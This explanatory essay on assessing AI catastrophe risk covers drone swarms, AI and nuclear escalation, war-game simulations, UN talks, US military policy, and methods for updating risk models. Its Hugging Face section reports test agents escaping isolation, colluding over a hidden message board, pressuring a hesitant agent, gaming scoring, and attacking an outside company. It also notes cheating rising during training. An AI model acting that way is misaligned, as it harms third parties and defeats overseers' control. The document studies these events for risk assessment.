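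The cost argument has held up better. Small attack drones in Ukraine cost several hundred dollars each, and most of them miss without autonomous navigation. If each drone costs $500, 20% of them succeed, and the cost is doubled to cover delivery, as Aguirre assumes, killing a million people would cost $5 billion, more than ten times what his figures imply. At an 80% success rate, it would cost $1.25 billion. Both estimates make the crude assumption that each successful drone kills one person.

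Delivering the drones would also be difficult. Most small drones fly only short distances, so an attacker would have to move huge numbers of them close to cities in several parts of the world without anyone noticing. Maas and colleagues doubted that a terrorist group could do this. A state might manage it, but states that want to threaten mass killing already have other weapons. The chapter's conclusion about swarms is therefore still plausible, but it now depends more on the difficulty of delivery and states' weak motive than on limits to production.

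The number of drones in Ukraine is much clearer than the extent to which they choose their own targets. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties, but that figure includes drones with human pilots. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) cites activists who say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in some conflicts, but that armies have not introduced them widely. A UN report suggested that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones may have independently attacked retreating soldiers in Libya.

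So $N$ in the equation may still be small, but it could rise much faster than it did for earlier weapons. An army that already has millions of drones with cameras and processors might need only new software to let many of them select targets, a change that an assessor could not predict by tracking factory output.

### The link with nuclear weapons

Maas and colleagues judged AI combined with nuclear weapons to be significantly more dangerous than swarms. Nuclear war could pass their million-death threshold without any new technology, so AI could add to the danger just by making such a war more likely. Suppose the chance of a nuclear war that kills 100 million people is 0.5% a year. If AI raised that chance by a tenth, to 0.55%, it would add 50,000 expected deaths a year. These numbers are invented, and real estimates of the chance of nuclear war vary enormously.

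A government could let AI authorise launches or choose targets, but Maas and colleagues found that few states seemed interested in this. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement leaves the chapter's other five routes open:

- AI speeds up a conflict, so leaders have less time to check a warning.
- It fails in a system that nuclear forces depend on, such as a power grid.
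- False information produced with AI misleads leaders about what is happening.
- Attackers use AI to break into nuclear command systems.
- Wider military use of AI upsets the balance between nuclear powers, for example by making hidden missiles easier to find.

Maas and colleagues also distinguish several kinds of escalation, which helps in estimating $p_e$. A state may escalate deliberately because it thinks it can win. Inadvertent escalation starts from wrong information, and accidental escalation results from a combination of human and technical failures. In catalytic escalation, a third party tricks two rivals into fighting each other. An adversary who learns how to make an autonomous weapon fail could trigger failures to provoke such a fight, and the failure rate and the chance of escalation would then rise together.

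Some of the chapter's premises about the nuclear link are also out of date. In 2023 the chapter found no evidence that states were systematically using AI in offensive cyber operations. The 2025 espionage campaign, in which a suspected Chinese state group used Claude for most of the work, weakens that premise, although it did not target nuclear systems. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Its expiry, though unrelated to AI, may make a given AI failure more dangerous by reducing what each side knows about the other.

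### Simulated crises

Nobody can measure how often a military accident leads to nuclear war, so researchers have used simulations to study how AI systems behave in a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At each turn, a model assessed the situation, announced its intentions and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement.

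Models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. Full strategic attacks were rare. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose to give in or withdraw. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games and much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

The 95% rate of nuclear use in these games is not an estimate of how often AI advice would turn a real crisis nuclear. Every game began with a confrontation between nuclear powers, and no real lives were at stake. The models also made the decisions themselves, whereas a real leader could reject their advice. Because only three models played the 21 games, the results are better evidence about those models in Payne's set-up than about AI in general. The most useful result is probably the effect of the deadline, which suggests that a change in the situation can alter the behaviour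 of an unchanged model.

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues asked 214 national security experts to play through a fictional US-China crisis in teams, then had language models simulate such teams. The models and the experts broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices varied with the model and its instructions. Telling a model that the players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference, which is a good reason not to substitute simulated players for real ones.

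This study is more informative than Payne's about what AI adds because it compares the models with human experts. Without a human group, nobody can tell whether a high rate of escalation comes from the models or from the scenario. But the experts knew that they were playing a game too, and the models were older than Payne's. Neither study tested autonomous weapons in the field. The studies can help an assessor decide which conditions, such as time pressure, to vary when estimating $p_e$, but they cannot provide its value.

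### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement.

Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of possible rules, but not on whether the rules should be binding. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called on governments to start negotiating a binding agreement with a one-year deadline. Seven countries formally proposed negotiations, but no major military power led the proposal.

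The conference ended in Geneva on 21 November with a weaker result. Governments will spend two more years working on a possible agreement. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate is to "develop" an agreement. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The talks should finish by 2028, and the outcome may still not be binding.

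The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, but an assessor shouldn't count a dedicated treaty as a defence before 2028. Even a strong treaty might do little to prevent escalation. Maas and colleagues observe that the debate has focused mostly on whether such weapons are lawful and respect human dignity, and less on how much destruction they could cause. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots wants a ban on weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control. A ban only on weapons that target people would still allow an autonomous submarine hunter, although sinking the wrong submarine might be far more likely to start a nuclear crisis than an attack by a banned weapon.

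### US policy and plans

The US Defense Department updated its directive on autonomous weapons in January 2023. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) explains that commanders and operators must still use these weapons with appropriate care and in line with the law of war. Breaking Defense reported at the time that the directive sets requirements for such weapons but prohibits none in particular.

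On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. CSIS notes that the policy had never had a fixed revision cycle. The deadline passed in early September, and the department does not appear to have announced a new version by the start of December.

Military doctrine has moved further towards autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes targeting guidance from April 2026 that foresees a shift from people starting actions to AI starting them while people monitor it. The guidance adds that future wars may be fast enough to require "completely autonomous systems", though it acknowledges serious moral and legal problems. A Pentagon official said that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That statement describes current practice, so it is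 consistent with the guidance but a poor basis for estimating $N$ a few years from now.

In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to spread autonomous systems across the armed forces. The command does not yet exist, and National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* calls it a concept, with an October 2027 deadline for a path to creating it. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the project's leaders issued further deadlines two months after the announcement.

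The army's plans may affect the risk sooner. It wants to speed up the introduction of autonomous artillery and missile systems, combat vehicles and reconnaissance systems by the 2028 fiscal year, which begins in October 2027. Plans for new weapons often slip, and some of these systems may let a person choose the target. But if the army keeps to its schedule, American forces could begin using them widely before the UN talks produce any rules.

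## How unforeseen developments upset an assessment

Risk estimates in all three domains depend on assumptions about what AI, attackers and defenders will do next, and several of those assumptions proved wrong within a year or two. Assessors can account for some surprises by correcting a number, but that isn't enough when a surprise reveals a route to catastrophe they never considered.

### Where a surprise enters the estimate

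| What surprises the assessor | Example | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| A capability arrives early or late | OpenAI's o3 matched the best team of virologists on a test over five years before most forecasters expected | AI capability, $C$ |
| The domain changes | Ukraine claimed it could make four million drones a year, after experts had counted limited production as an obstacle to swarm attacks | The state of the domain, $D$ |
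| The link between them changes | A cloud lab starts taking orders from AI systems, so the same advice can now lead to a finished experiment | The probabilities used in $f$ |
| Something happens that nobody listed | AI agents attack an outside company while their developer is testing them | The list of scenarios |

A surprise about AI capability, the domain or the link between them changes estimates the assessor has already made. Suppose an assessor lists three scenarios and expects them to cause 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 catastrophes a year, or 0.10 in total. If a capability arrives early and doubles the risk from the first scenario, the assessor raises that estimate to 0.10 and the total to 0.15.

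Now suppose that another scenario, which nobody has thought of, also produces 0.10 catastrophes a year. The true total is the sum over both kinds of scenario:

$$L_{\text{true}} = \sum_{\text{listed}} L_s + \sum_{\text{unlisted}} L_s$$

The assessor's total covers only the listed scenarios, so the estimate is still 0.10 when the true total is 0.20. Better data on the three listed scenarios would not correct this error, and a simulation would not either, because it varies only the parameters it contains. A range of 0.06 to 0.16 could accurately reflect the uncertainty about the listed scenarios and still exclude the true total.

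A changed link is not always easy to distinguish from a new scenario. A practical test is whether the model has a parameter that the assessor could adjust to represent what happened. If it doesn't, the model itself has to change.

### Surprises in both directions

In one Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median forecast for AI's score on a hard coding benchmark was 14%, but the score later reached 33%. An assessor who had allowed for an error of a factor of two either way would have considered scores from 7% to 28%, and still missed the result. One miss proves little, because half of all results should exceed a good median forecast. But the virology forecasts and Cotra's prediction about time horizons were wrong in the same direction, which is harder to attribute to chance.

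Forecasters have also expected too much of AI, for example when they overestimated how well beginners would do in the laboratory trial. An earlier RAND study found that a language model made little difference to teams planning a biological attack in an exercise. Such a reassuring result applies only to the scenario tested. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) ask whether the same teams might later have arrived at a deadlier weapon or found other harmful uses for the model.

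Errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose an assessor thinks a model knows half as much as it does, but that its knowledge helps an attacker twice as much as it does. The resulting risk estimate is correct, so nobody looks for either mistake. If a commercial service then removes a practical obstacle to using that knowledge, making it as useful as the assessor had thought, the true risk doubles while the estimate stays the same. Checking capability and uplift separately, rather than only the final estimate, would have caught both errors.

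### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It used a test called ExploitGym, in which an AI agent (a model that acts through tools) must break into a program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some using GPT-5.6 Sol and others using a research model it did not plan to release. The agents had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products because the aim was to see what the models could do.

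OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave each other messages on a shared internal service. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

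Most of this activity began with tasks that the agents could not solve. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents had already found a shortcut for producing the flags, but they wrongly assumed that the scoring software would also check how they had obtained them. The attack gave them access to Hugging Face's servers and a limited amount of private data but did not improve their scores.

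Accounts of the agents' motive have changed. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models were looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets. A month later, METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI still describes looking up solutions as a primary motive, although it too found that many agents were reasoning about the scoring software. The difference matters for prevention because keeping answers off outside servers would remove only the motive to look for them there. Letting agents report that a task is impossible might weaken both motives.

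Hugging Face lost little, so the attack was far from catastrophic. But a risk model that omits this kind of attacker also omits the more damaging attacks such an attacker might carry out.

### Why models of human misuse missed it

In SaferAI's equation, expected harm is proportional to the number of actors who attempt an attack. Nobody at OpenAI was trying to break into Hugging Face, so counting only human attackers would have given an expected harm of zero, however capable the models were. Jackson and colleagues point out that analysts designed established cyber risk frameworks around human threats, and that these frameworks do not account for AI systems as attackers in their own right.

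Some defences were also weaker here than a risk model of human misuse would suggest. Restricting access to a powerful AI model is supposed to lower the risk, but OpenAI had not released the research model behind most of the attack. SaferAI's simulated experts expected fear of the police to limit the number of attempts, but there is no reason to think this would restrain an AI agent.

A scenario for this kind of attacker needs different parameters. An assessor would have to estimate how many training and test runs a developer does, how often agents get past their isolation, how often they then reach an outside system, and how much damage they do there. Several of these depend on the developer's choices. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concludes that the safeguards in OpenAI's public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. METR did not check this claim,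 but if it is true, a developer could lower the risk by using the same safeguards in its own tests.

The success rate is also difficult to estimate from tests of single agents. In a hypothetical attack with three steps, any one agent has a 5% chance of working out each step. An agent working alone completes all three once in 8,000 tries on average. If 1,200 agents work separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 14%. If they share what they learn, some agent will almost certainly solve each step and pass the answer on to the others. METR found that the agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone.

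Working in a group can also change what an agent is willing to do. OpenAI describes an agent that paused after recognising that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. A propensity test that runs one agent alone cannot measure the effect of such pressure.

### Signs that came before the attack

OpenAI's timeline begins on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file. Two weeks later, an agent gained unintended internet access. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the agents' message board. They repaired the shared service, which incidentally erased the board, and testing resumed. Agents had rebuilt the board by 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw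 warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

An assessment written inside OpenAI in June could therefore have included this scenario, but outsiders had no access to the evidence. A rule requiring a review after any unauthorised contact between agents would have led to one before the tests resumed.

When OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model, it found that complex cheating and severe forms of unauthorised communication had become more frequent as the run went on. It used monitoring that it had improved after the attack, so the trend might have been much harder to see at the time. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to determine whether the misbehaviour emerged suddenly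 or unexpectedly. A risk indicator could give some warning if such behaviour usually builds up gradually, but assessors will have to rely on containment if it appears all at once.

The account of events before and after the attack comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the outside researchers examined only the days around the attack. The three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises and had about 1,300 very long transcripts to review, so they left much of the reading to AI agents that METR itself calls "often-unreliable".

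### Had anyone foreseen it?

Much of the incident had precedents or had appeared in earlier warnings. Researchers have known for about a decade that AI systems find unintended ways to score well. In a well-known case, an agent playing a boat-racing game kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. In 2023 Toby Shevlane and colleagues, whom Carpenter and colleagues quote, warned that highly capable models "could find creative strategies for achieving their goals" and also mentioned environments with many interacting agents. Carpenter and colleagues include machines among the possible actors in a catastrophe.

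In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) examines how several harms from AI could combine into a catastrophe, assuming that AI agents will not use "radically unexpected strategies in pursuit of seemingly innocuous goals". He does not predict that this will hold, and he says that his conclusions depend on it. This is good practice, because readers can tell which part of the analysis to revisit after July 2026. Bales also covers accidents that involve no human misuse, but his examples are of flawed systems that fail at their work, such as a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian. They do not include agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, which were competent at something nobody had asked them to do.

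Apparently nobody had described hundreds of agents in a test jointly attacking an outside company to deceive a scoring program. Even one of the outside investigators titled an essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and it calls the incident "a major warning shot". AI safety researchers knew of the general danger but not this form of it, and the cyber risk models included neither. This was probably in part because analysts had classed cyberattacks as misuse and disobedient AI as loss of control, and had modelled the two separately.

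### Writing disasters down before they happen

Carpenter and colleagues propose a routine for finding missing scenarios. They divide possible catastrophes into events people have observed, events people have imagined but not yet observed, and events nobody has imagined. Events can move from unimagined to imagined, and from imagined to observed, but never back. Waiting for unimagined events to happen would be slow and very damaging, so they aim to imagine more of them beforehand.

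The main obstacle is that people tend to treat the worst event they remember as the worst that can happen. The writer Nassim Taleb calls this the Lucretius problem, after the Roman poet. A hospital that has never lost power for more than three days might store only three days of fuel, even though a two-week blackout is possible.

Carpenter and colleagues' method, which they call dark speculation, uses two separate groups. One writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, with named places, actors and decisions. The other, made up of insurance underwriters or similar specialists, estimates how likely that catastrophe is and how much it would cost. The second group also updates its estimates to account for real events. The organisers publish the story with a revised total for the risk, and the process starts again.

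The US government already does something similar for terrorism. It has sent insurers a scenario in which a bomb spreads radioactive material from a particular street corner in Atlanta at a stated time, and asked for their likely losses. This detail lets an insurer look up which of its customers are in the affected area. It can also show where somebody might have prevented the disaster. But in this exercise insurers mainly have to estimate losses, which they know how to do. Dark speculation also requires a probability, which is much harder to estimate for an event without precedent.

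The formal model in *Dark Speculation* compares an analyst who uses this method with one who doesn't. In simplified form, a catastrophe of some imagined type happens $\lambda$ times a year on average and costs $\xi$ each time, so the expected yearly loss is $\lambda\xi$. The analyst who doesn't speculate notices only a share $\pi$ of this risk and misses the rest:

$$\text{missed loss} = (1 - \pi)\,\lambda\,\xi$$

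If a catastrophe has a rate of 0.02 a year and costs $50 billion, the expected loss is $1 billion a year. An analyst who counts only 30% of that loss reports $300 million and misses $700 million. The shortfall grows with each additional type of catastrophe the analyst neglects. This analyst and one who counts the full loss both miss whatever nobody has imagined, so the model leaves that out of the comparison.

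The comparison favors speculation almost by construction, because the model measures the unspeculative analyst's error against the speculators' own estimate and assumes that the underwriters' mistakes about losses average out to zero. If the underwriters instead overestimate the loss threefold, the true figure is about $333 million, and the analyst who reported $300 million without speculating is much closer than the one who reported $1 billion. The model can help explain when speculation is useful, but experiments are needed to find out whether speculation improves real estimates, and Carpenter and colleagues say that the best test is to try it.

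They also model the case where the analyst who doesn't speculate improves with time, and find that speculation is then most valuable early on. A sponsor should pay for another round as long as the expected benefit exceeds the cost. This rule is hard to apply because the benefit depends on a catastrophe nobody has thought of yet.

Other assumptions are less realistic. In the model, catastrophes arrive independently and at a constant rate, but real attacks may cluster after someone discovers a new method. Attackers might also learn from the published scenarios, as might a misaligned AI system, which could then choose kinds of harm that its overseers had not described. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some scenarios private, although fewer people could then spot mistakes in them.

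No one can know whether such a process would have produced the Hugging Face scenario. If it had, the underwriters might well have given the scenario a tiny probability. But it would have been on the list, and OpenAI's observations in late May would have been a reason to raise its probability.

### Estimating how much is missing

Writing more scenarios reduces the number of missing ones without revealing how many are left. A rough measure comes from Alan Turing and his wartime colleague I. J. Good, who worked out how to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a type not seen before. If $N$ is the number of observations and $N_1$ is the number whose type has occurred only once, then

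$$P(\text{new type}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N}$$

Suppose a register contains 20 incidents, and six of them are the only one of their type. The chance that the next incident will be of a new type is about 6/20, or 30%. To see why, imagine picking one of the 20 at random and treating it as the latest. In six cases out of 20, none of the other 19 would share its type, so it would count as new.

The estimate is imprecise because there are so few incidents. If the other 14 consist of three types that occurred twice and one that occurred eight times, the 30% estimate has an approximate 95% interval of about zero to 60%. The estimate also depends on how finely the assessor sorts incidents. If "cyberattack on a technology company" is one type, the attack on Hugging Face was not a new type of incident. If the type has to include the attacker's identity and motive, nearly every incident is the only one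 of its type and the estimate approaches 100%.

Changing conditions are a bigger problem, because the method assumes that future incidents come from the same mixture of types as past ones. Suppose the first 15 incidents happened before AI agents were in wide use, and only two of them were one-offs. An assessor would have put the chance that the next incident would be of a new type at 2/15, or 13%. Then agents spread, and four of the next five incidents are of new types. Pooling all 20 incidents gives 30%, which fits neither period. Using only the latest five doesn't help either, because they are all of different types, so the formula gives 100%.

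Even a sound Good–Turing estimate would measure only how often new types of incident appear, not how much harm they do, and many of them could be trivial. The estimate is best used as a warning that the list of scenarios may be incomplete. If a third of recent incidents fit no scenario on the list, an assessor should not present the combined risk of the listed scenarios as the total risk.

### Can imagined disasters justify anything?

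A sceptic may object that anyone free to invent catastrophes can justify any precaution. Suppose somebody describes an AI disaster that would cost $100 trillion and guesses that it has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year. The expected loss is $100 billion a year, enough to outweigh most of the benefits in a cost-benefit study, even though no evidence supports the guess. Carpenter and colleagues call a catastrophe a "red line event" if its expected cost would lead a regulator to prohibit or delay AI, and they accept that frightened writers and underwriters could together produce a false one.

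Defenders of separate pricing reply that it imposes discipline, because the underwriters did not write the story and have no stake in whether it is frightening. They can ask how each step would happen and who might intervene. If they put the chance at one in 10 million, the expected loss falls to $10 million a year and the story no longer dominates the decision.

This works well when a story contains a weak step that a specialist can identify, but less well for the largest disasters. The formal version of the reply assumes that underwriters' errors about probability get smaller as the imagined disaster gets bigger, but there is usually less evidence about bigger disasters. Nobody has data that could distinguish one in 1,000 from one in 10 million for an unprecedented event, and in this example choosing one over the other changes the answer by a factor of 10,000. Pricing is valuable because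 it makes people state and defend their probabilities, but it cannot make those probabilities reliable.

### Choosing without trusted probabilities

In robust decision-making, a method that researchers at RAND developed, analysts calculate how each available policy would perform in many possible futures, often thousands, instead of relying on a single set of probabilities. They look for a policy that does tolerably well in nearly all of these futures, and for the conditions in which each policy fails.

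An invented example compares four policies for protecting infrastructure across three possible futures. Each entry is a policy's total yearly cost in one future, in billions of dollars, including the damage and the cost of the policy itself. A policy's *regret* in a given future is its total cost minus that of the best policy for that future.

| Policy | AI progress slows | AI mainly helps human attackers | AI agents attack on their own | Largest regret |
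|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new measures | 0 | 30 | 30 | 22 |
| Restrict access to the best models | 3 | 8 | 28 | 17 |
| Backups and manual controls | 5 | 12 | 11 | 5 |
| Ban new models | 20 | 18 | 15 | 20 |

Backups and manual controls never cost more than $5 billion above the best choice, so they are the most robust of the four policies. Although one of the futures is frightening, the ban does badly by the same test because it is so expensive in the others. Adding a terrible future to the table therefore does not automatically favour the most drastic policy, which partly answers the worry about imagined disasters.

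The table also shows which disagreements affect the choice of policy. If slow progress and better human attackers are equally likely, restricting access has the lowest average cost as long as the chance of agents attacking on their own is below 15%. Above 15%, backups have the lowest average cost. Two experts who put the chance at 1% and 10% can therefore choose between these policies without settling their disagreement. If they put it at 5% and 40%, they would need to either settle it or choose backups and accept a slightly higher cost if the danger never appears.

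The method still depends on estimates of the costs, and a future with extreme enough losses would dominate the regrets much as it dominates an expected value. Analysts can also include only the futures they have thought of, which is another reason to prefer measures that work whatever causes the harm. Manual controls can help restore power after an attack by criminals, a state or AI agents, and after an accident that nobody imagined, while restricting access to a model stops only the people who would have misused it.

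## Keeping an assessment up to date

An assessment of AI risk contains dozens of assumptions about attackers, defences and AI systems, and some go out of date faster than others. Redoing the whole assessment after every piece of news would take too long, so assessors need to know which assumptions a change has overturned and which parts of the estimate depend on them.

### Recording what the estimate assumes

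Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants wanted a system that lists the assumptions behind each parameter, with the evidence for each assumption and the assessors' confidence in it. The people maintaining the risk model could then see which assumptions new information is most likely to have overturned.

Each entry also needs a date and an indicator, meaning something measurable that would show the assumption had failed. In a biosecurity assessment, one entry might be that beginners rarely complete the laboratory work, even with AI, with the Active Site trial as evidence. Its date should be summer 2025, when the trial took place, not 2026, when the results came out. Confidence might be high for the models in the trial and low for newer ones. Suitable indicators would be the results of new trials and the number of cloud labs that accept orders from AI systems.

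If an assessment published in December 2026 depends mainly on this entry, its most important evidence is already more than a year old. Dating each entry makes it easy for readers to see that the evidence is older than the assessment.

Somebody also has to watch the indicators. Jackson and colleagues suggest using threat intelligence, incident databases and logs of how attackers use AI models, but no single organisation has all of these. Even within one company, information may not reach the right people, as happened at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face. An indicator helps only if the person who sees it knows which assumption it affects and whom to tell.

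### What should set off a review

A review trigger is an event or measurement, chosen in advance, that requires assessors to redo part of the assessment. The triggers in this table are invented examples.

| Change | Trigger | What to re-estimate |
|---|---|---|
| New capability | A model completes a test task that stands in for a bottleneck | Success at that step, and which step is now the hardest |
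| Lost defence | DNA screening software misses more than 10% of dangerous sequences in a test | The chance that an order gets through |
| Wider access | An open-weight model matches a restricted one on a chosen benchmark | The number of attackers, and the protection from developers' safeguards |
| Near miss | An AI agent escapes its test environment but does no damage | The list of scenarios, then how often such escapes happen |

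One trigger can affect several parameters. Suppose attackers make 40 attempts a year and each has a 0.5% chance of success, so the assessor expects 0.2 successes a year. Then an open-weight model becomes as capable as a restricted one. The number of attempts rises to 60, and the chance of success rises to 0.8% because the new model has no safeguards. The assessor should now expect 0.48 successes a year, but updating only the number of attempts would give 0.3. The assumption records should therefore show which parameters depend on each entry.

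If no parameter in the model can represent an incident, the assessor has to add a scenario. The assessor also has to review older incidents, because some that looked trivial may be early cases of the new scenario. After July 2026, for example, an assessor might re-examine earlier reports of AI agents contacting one another without permission. The new scenario needs its own assumptions and triggers, or the next assessor will treat it as fixed.

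### Fixed dates, event triggers and continuous monitoring

Fixed review dates are easy to plan for and hard to avoid. They also catch slow changes that never produce a striking event, such as a gradual fall in the cost of an attack. But with reviews every six months, a change goes unexamined for three months on average, and sometimes for nearly six. When little has changed, a review wastes the time of experts, who are scarce.

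Event triggers respond faster, but only to events that somebody anticipated and somebody reports. They can also miss a rise in risk that happens in many small steps, unless the assessor measures the total change since a fixed starting date.

Continuous monitoring catches gradual changes sooner than a review on a fixed date would, but it is expensive and produces false alarms. If an assessor checks 20 indicators every week and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, they can expect about ten false alarms a year. Monitoring also covers only the indicators that somebody chose to measure.

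Workshop participants did not agree on how often to update a risk model. They generally agreed that important new evidence should prompt updates and that a fixed schedule alone is not enough. Jackson and colleagues give some possible triggers: a more capable model, a new kind of attack campaign and the failure of a core assumption. Participants also worried that the field has too few people and too little money to keep up. A sensible compromise is to continuously monitor a few indicators that take little time or money to track, define triggers for the largest changes, and hold a full review on a fixed date to catch anything the other two miss.

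### How far below the danger level to set a threshold

Companies often tie safeguards to a capability threshold. A threshold set exactly at the dangerous level would be too late, because AI keeps improving while testers work and while defenders respond. If capability doubles every $d$ months, the threshold should be no higher than

$$\text{threshold} = \frac{\text{dangerous level}}{2^{(i+t+a)/d}}$$

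where $i$ is the number of months between rounds of testing, $t$ is how long the tests take and $a$ is how long defences take to adapt. The full interval $i$ counts because a model could cross the threshold just after one round and go unnoticed until the next.

Suppose a 40-hour time horizon would be dangerous. Testers run a round every six months, each round takes one month, and new safeguards take three months, for a total of ten months. If the time horizon doubles every four months, the margin is $2^{10/4}$, or about 5.7, so the threshold should be about seven hours. METR's fastest and slowest doubling times give thresholds of roughly 4 and 14 hours.

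Preparing the safeguards in advance would remove the three-month delay and reduce the margin to 3.4-fold. Some defences take longer, such as the US rules on DNA screening, which take full effect about 11 months after publication. If a relevant ability in biology doubled every four months, an 11-month delay would require a 23-fold margin. A threshold that far below the danger level would restrict many harmless models, so it makes more sense to start building slow defences before any model reaches a threshold.

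Changes in the domain can also make a threshold obsolete. If a new commercial service makes an attack easier, a less capable model may be enough to carry it out, and the threshold has to come down even though AI has not improved.

According to Anthropic's log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), its original policy mentioned a sixfold buffer, measured by how far developers scale up a model. The company's evaluations in one domain were not designed to establish that buffer. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the number with a requirement to estimate informally how further development would affect a model, because it considered the science too immature to predict the right buffer.

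Uncertainty about growth is a reason for a larger margin. Nobody can calculate the margin exactly, as the range from four to 14 hours shows, but a rough number that the company revised openly would have been easier for outsiders to check than an informal estimate. A formula based on steady growth still gives no protection against a sudden jump. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly as models grow.

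### The EU Code and Anthropic's policy

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, calls for updates both on fixed dates and after certain events. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A signatory must update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risk. The Code's examples include a change in the model's capabilities, a serious incident or near miss involving that model or a similar one, and evidence that the earlier assessment was inaccurate. If a change to the model requires an update, the developer must finish the update before releasing the changed model.

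For their most capable models, signatories must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions. They have to reassess their overall safety framework at least once a year.

The trigger for incidents involving similar models is valuable because it could, for example, oblige developers other than OpenAI to review their own models after the attack on Hugging Face. The Code is weaker on the quality of the updated assessment. Jackson and colleagues note that it requires "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and that experts do not agree on what it is. A developer could therefore update its assessment by every deadline and still use a poor risk model.

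Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, also uses both methods. It requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the risks as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so readers may be relying on information that is seven months old just before the next report appears. The company must also explain how its safeguards have changed since the last report and whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the remaining risk.

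Between Risk Reports, the company must write a separate analysis in two cases. The first is the public release of a model that is significantly more capable than every model whose risks the company has already analysed publicly. The second is a finding that a model used inside the company could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those models do. In the second case, the company has 30 days to publish its analysis.

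Both triggers compare a new model with earlier ones, so a series of small improvements might never set them off, though the regular Risk Reports should capture the cumulative change. Neither trigger covers changes in the domain, which is a larger gap. If a country stopped screening DNA orders, or another developer's agents attacked a company, the policy would not require a new analysis until the next Risk Report.

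Anthropic's experience also shows why more frequent reviews are not always better. Its first policy required evaluations every three months. Anthropic reports that it once finished three days late because its teams were improving their methods, and it later extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Under the current policy, it publishes a system card with each new model and writes the more thorough Risk Reports less often.

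Readers comparing Risk Reports have to check for changes in the thresholds as well as in the models. The August report has a section on policy changes since the previous report, including new thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for automated AI research. It also lists the main claims behind its conclusion about misalignment, such as that its "threat modeling is sufficient". Readers can therefore challenge each claim separately, although the report mostly expresses likelihood in phrases such as "somewhat unlikely".

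An outside review can reveal problems with an assessment's method even when the reviewer agrees with its conclusion. Zvi Mowshowitz's October 2026 blog post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that METR questioned the method of Anthropic's Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low. A correct conclusion from a doubtful method deserves less trust at the next update, when the method has to work for a more capable model. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only if the trust that helps oversee the company requests one, or if a report both covers models that could automate AI research and leaves out information that outsiders would need to judge the risk.

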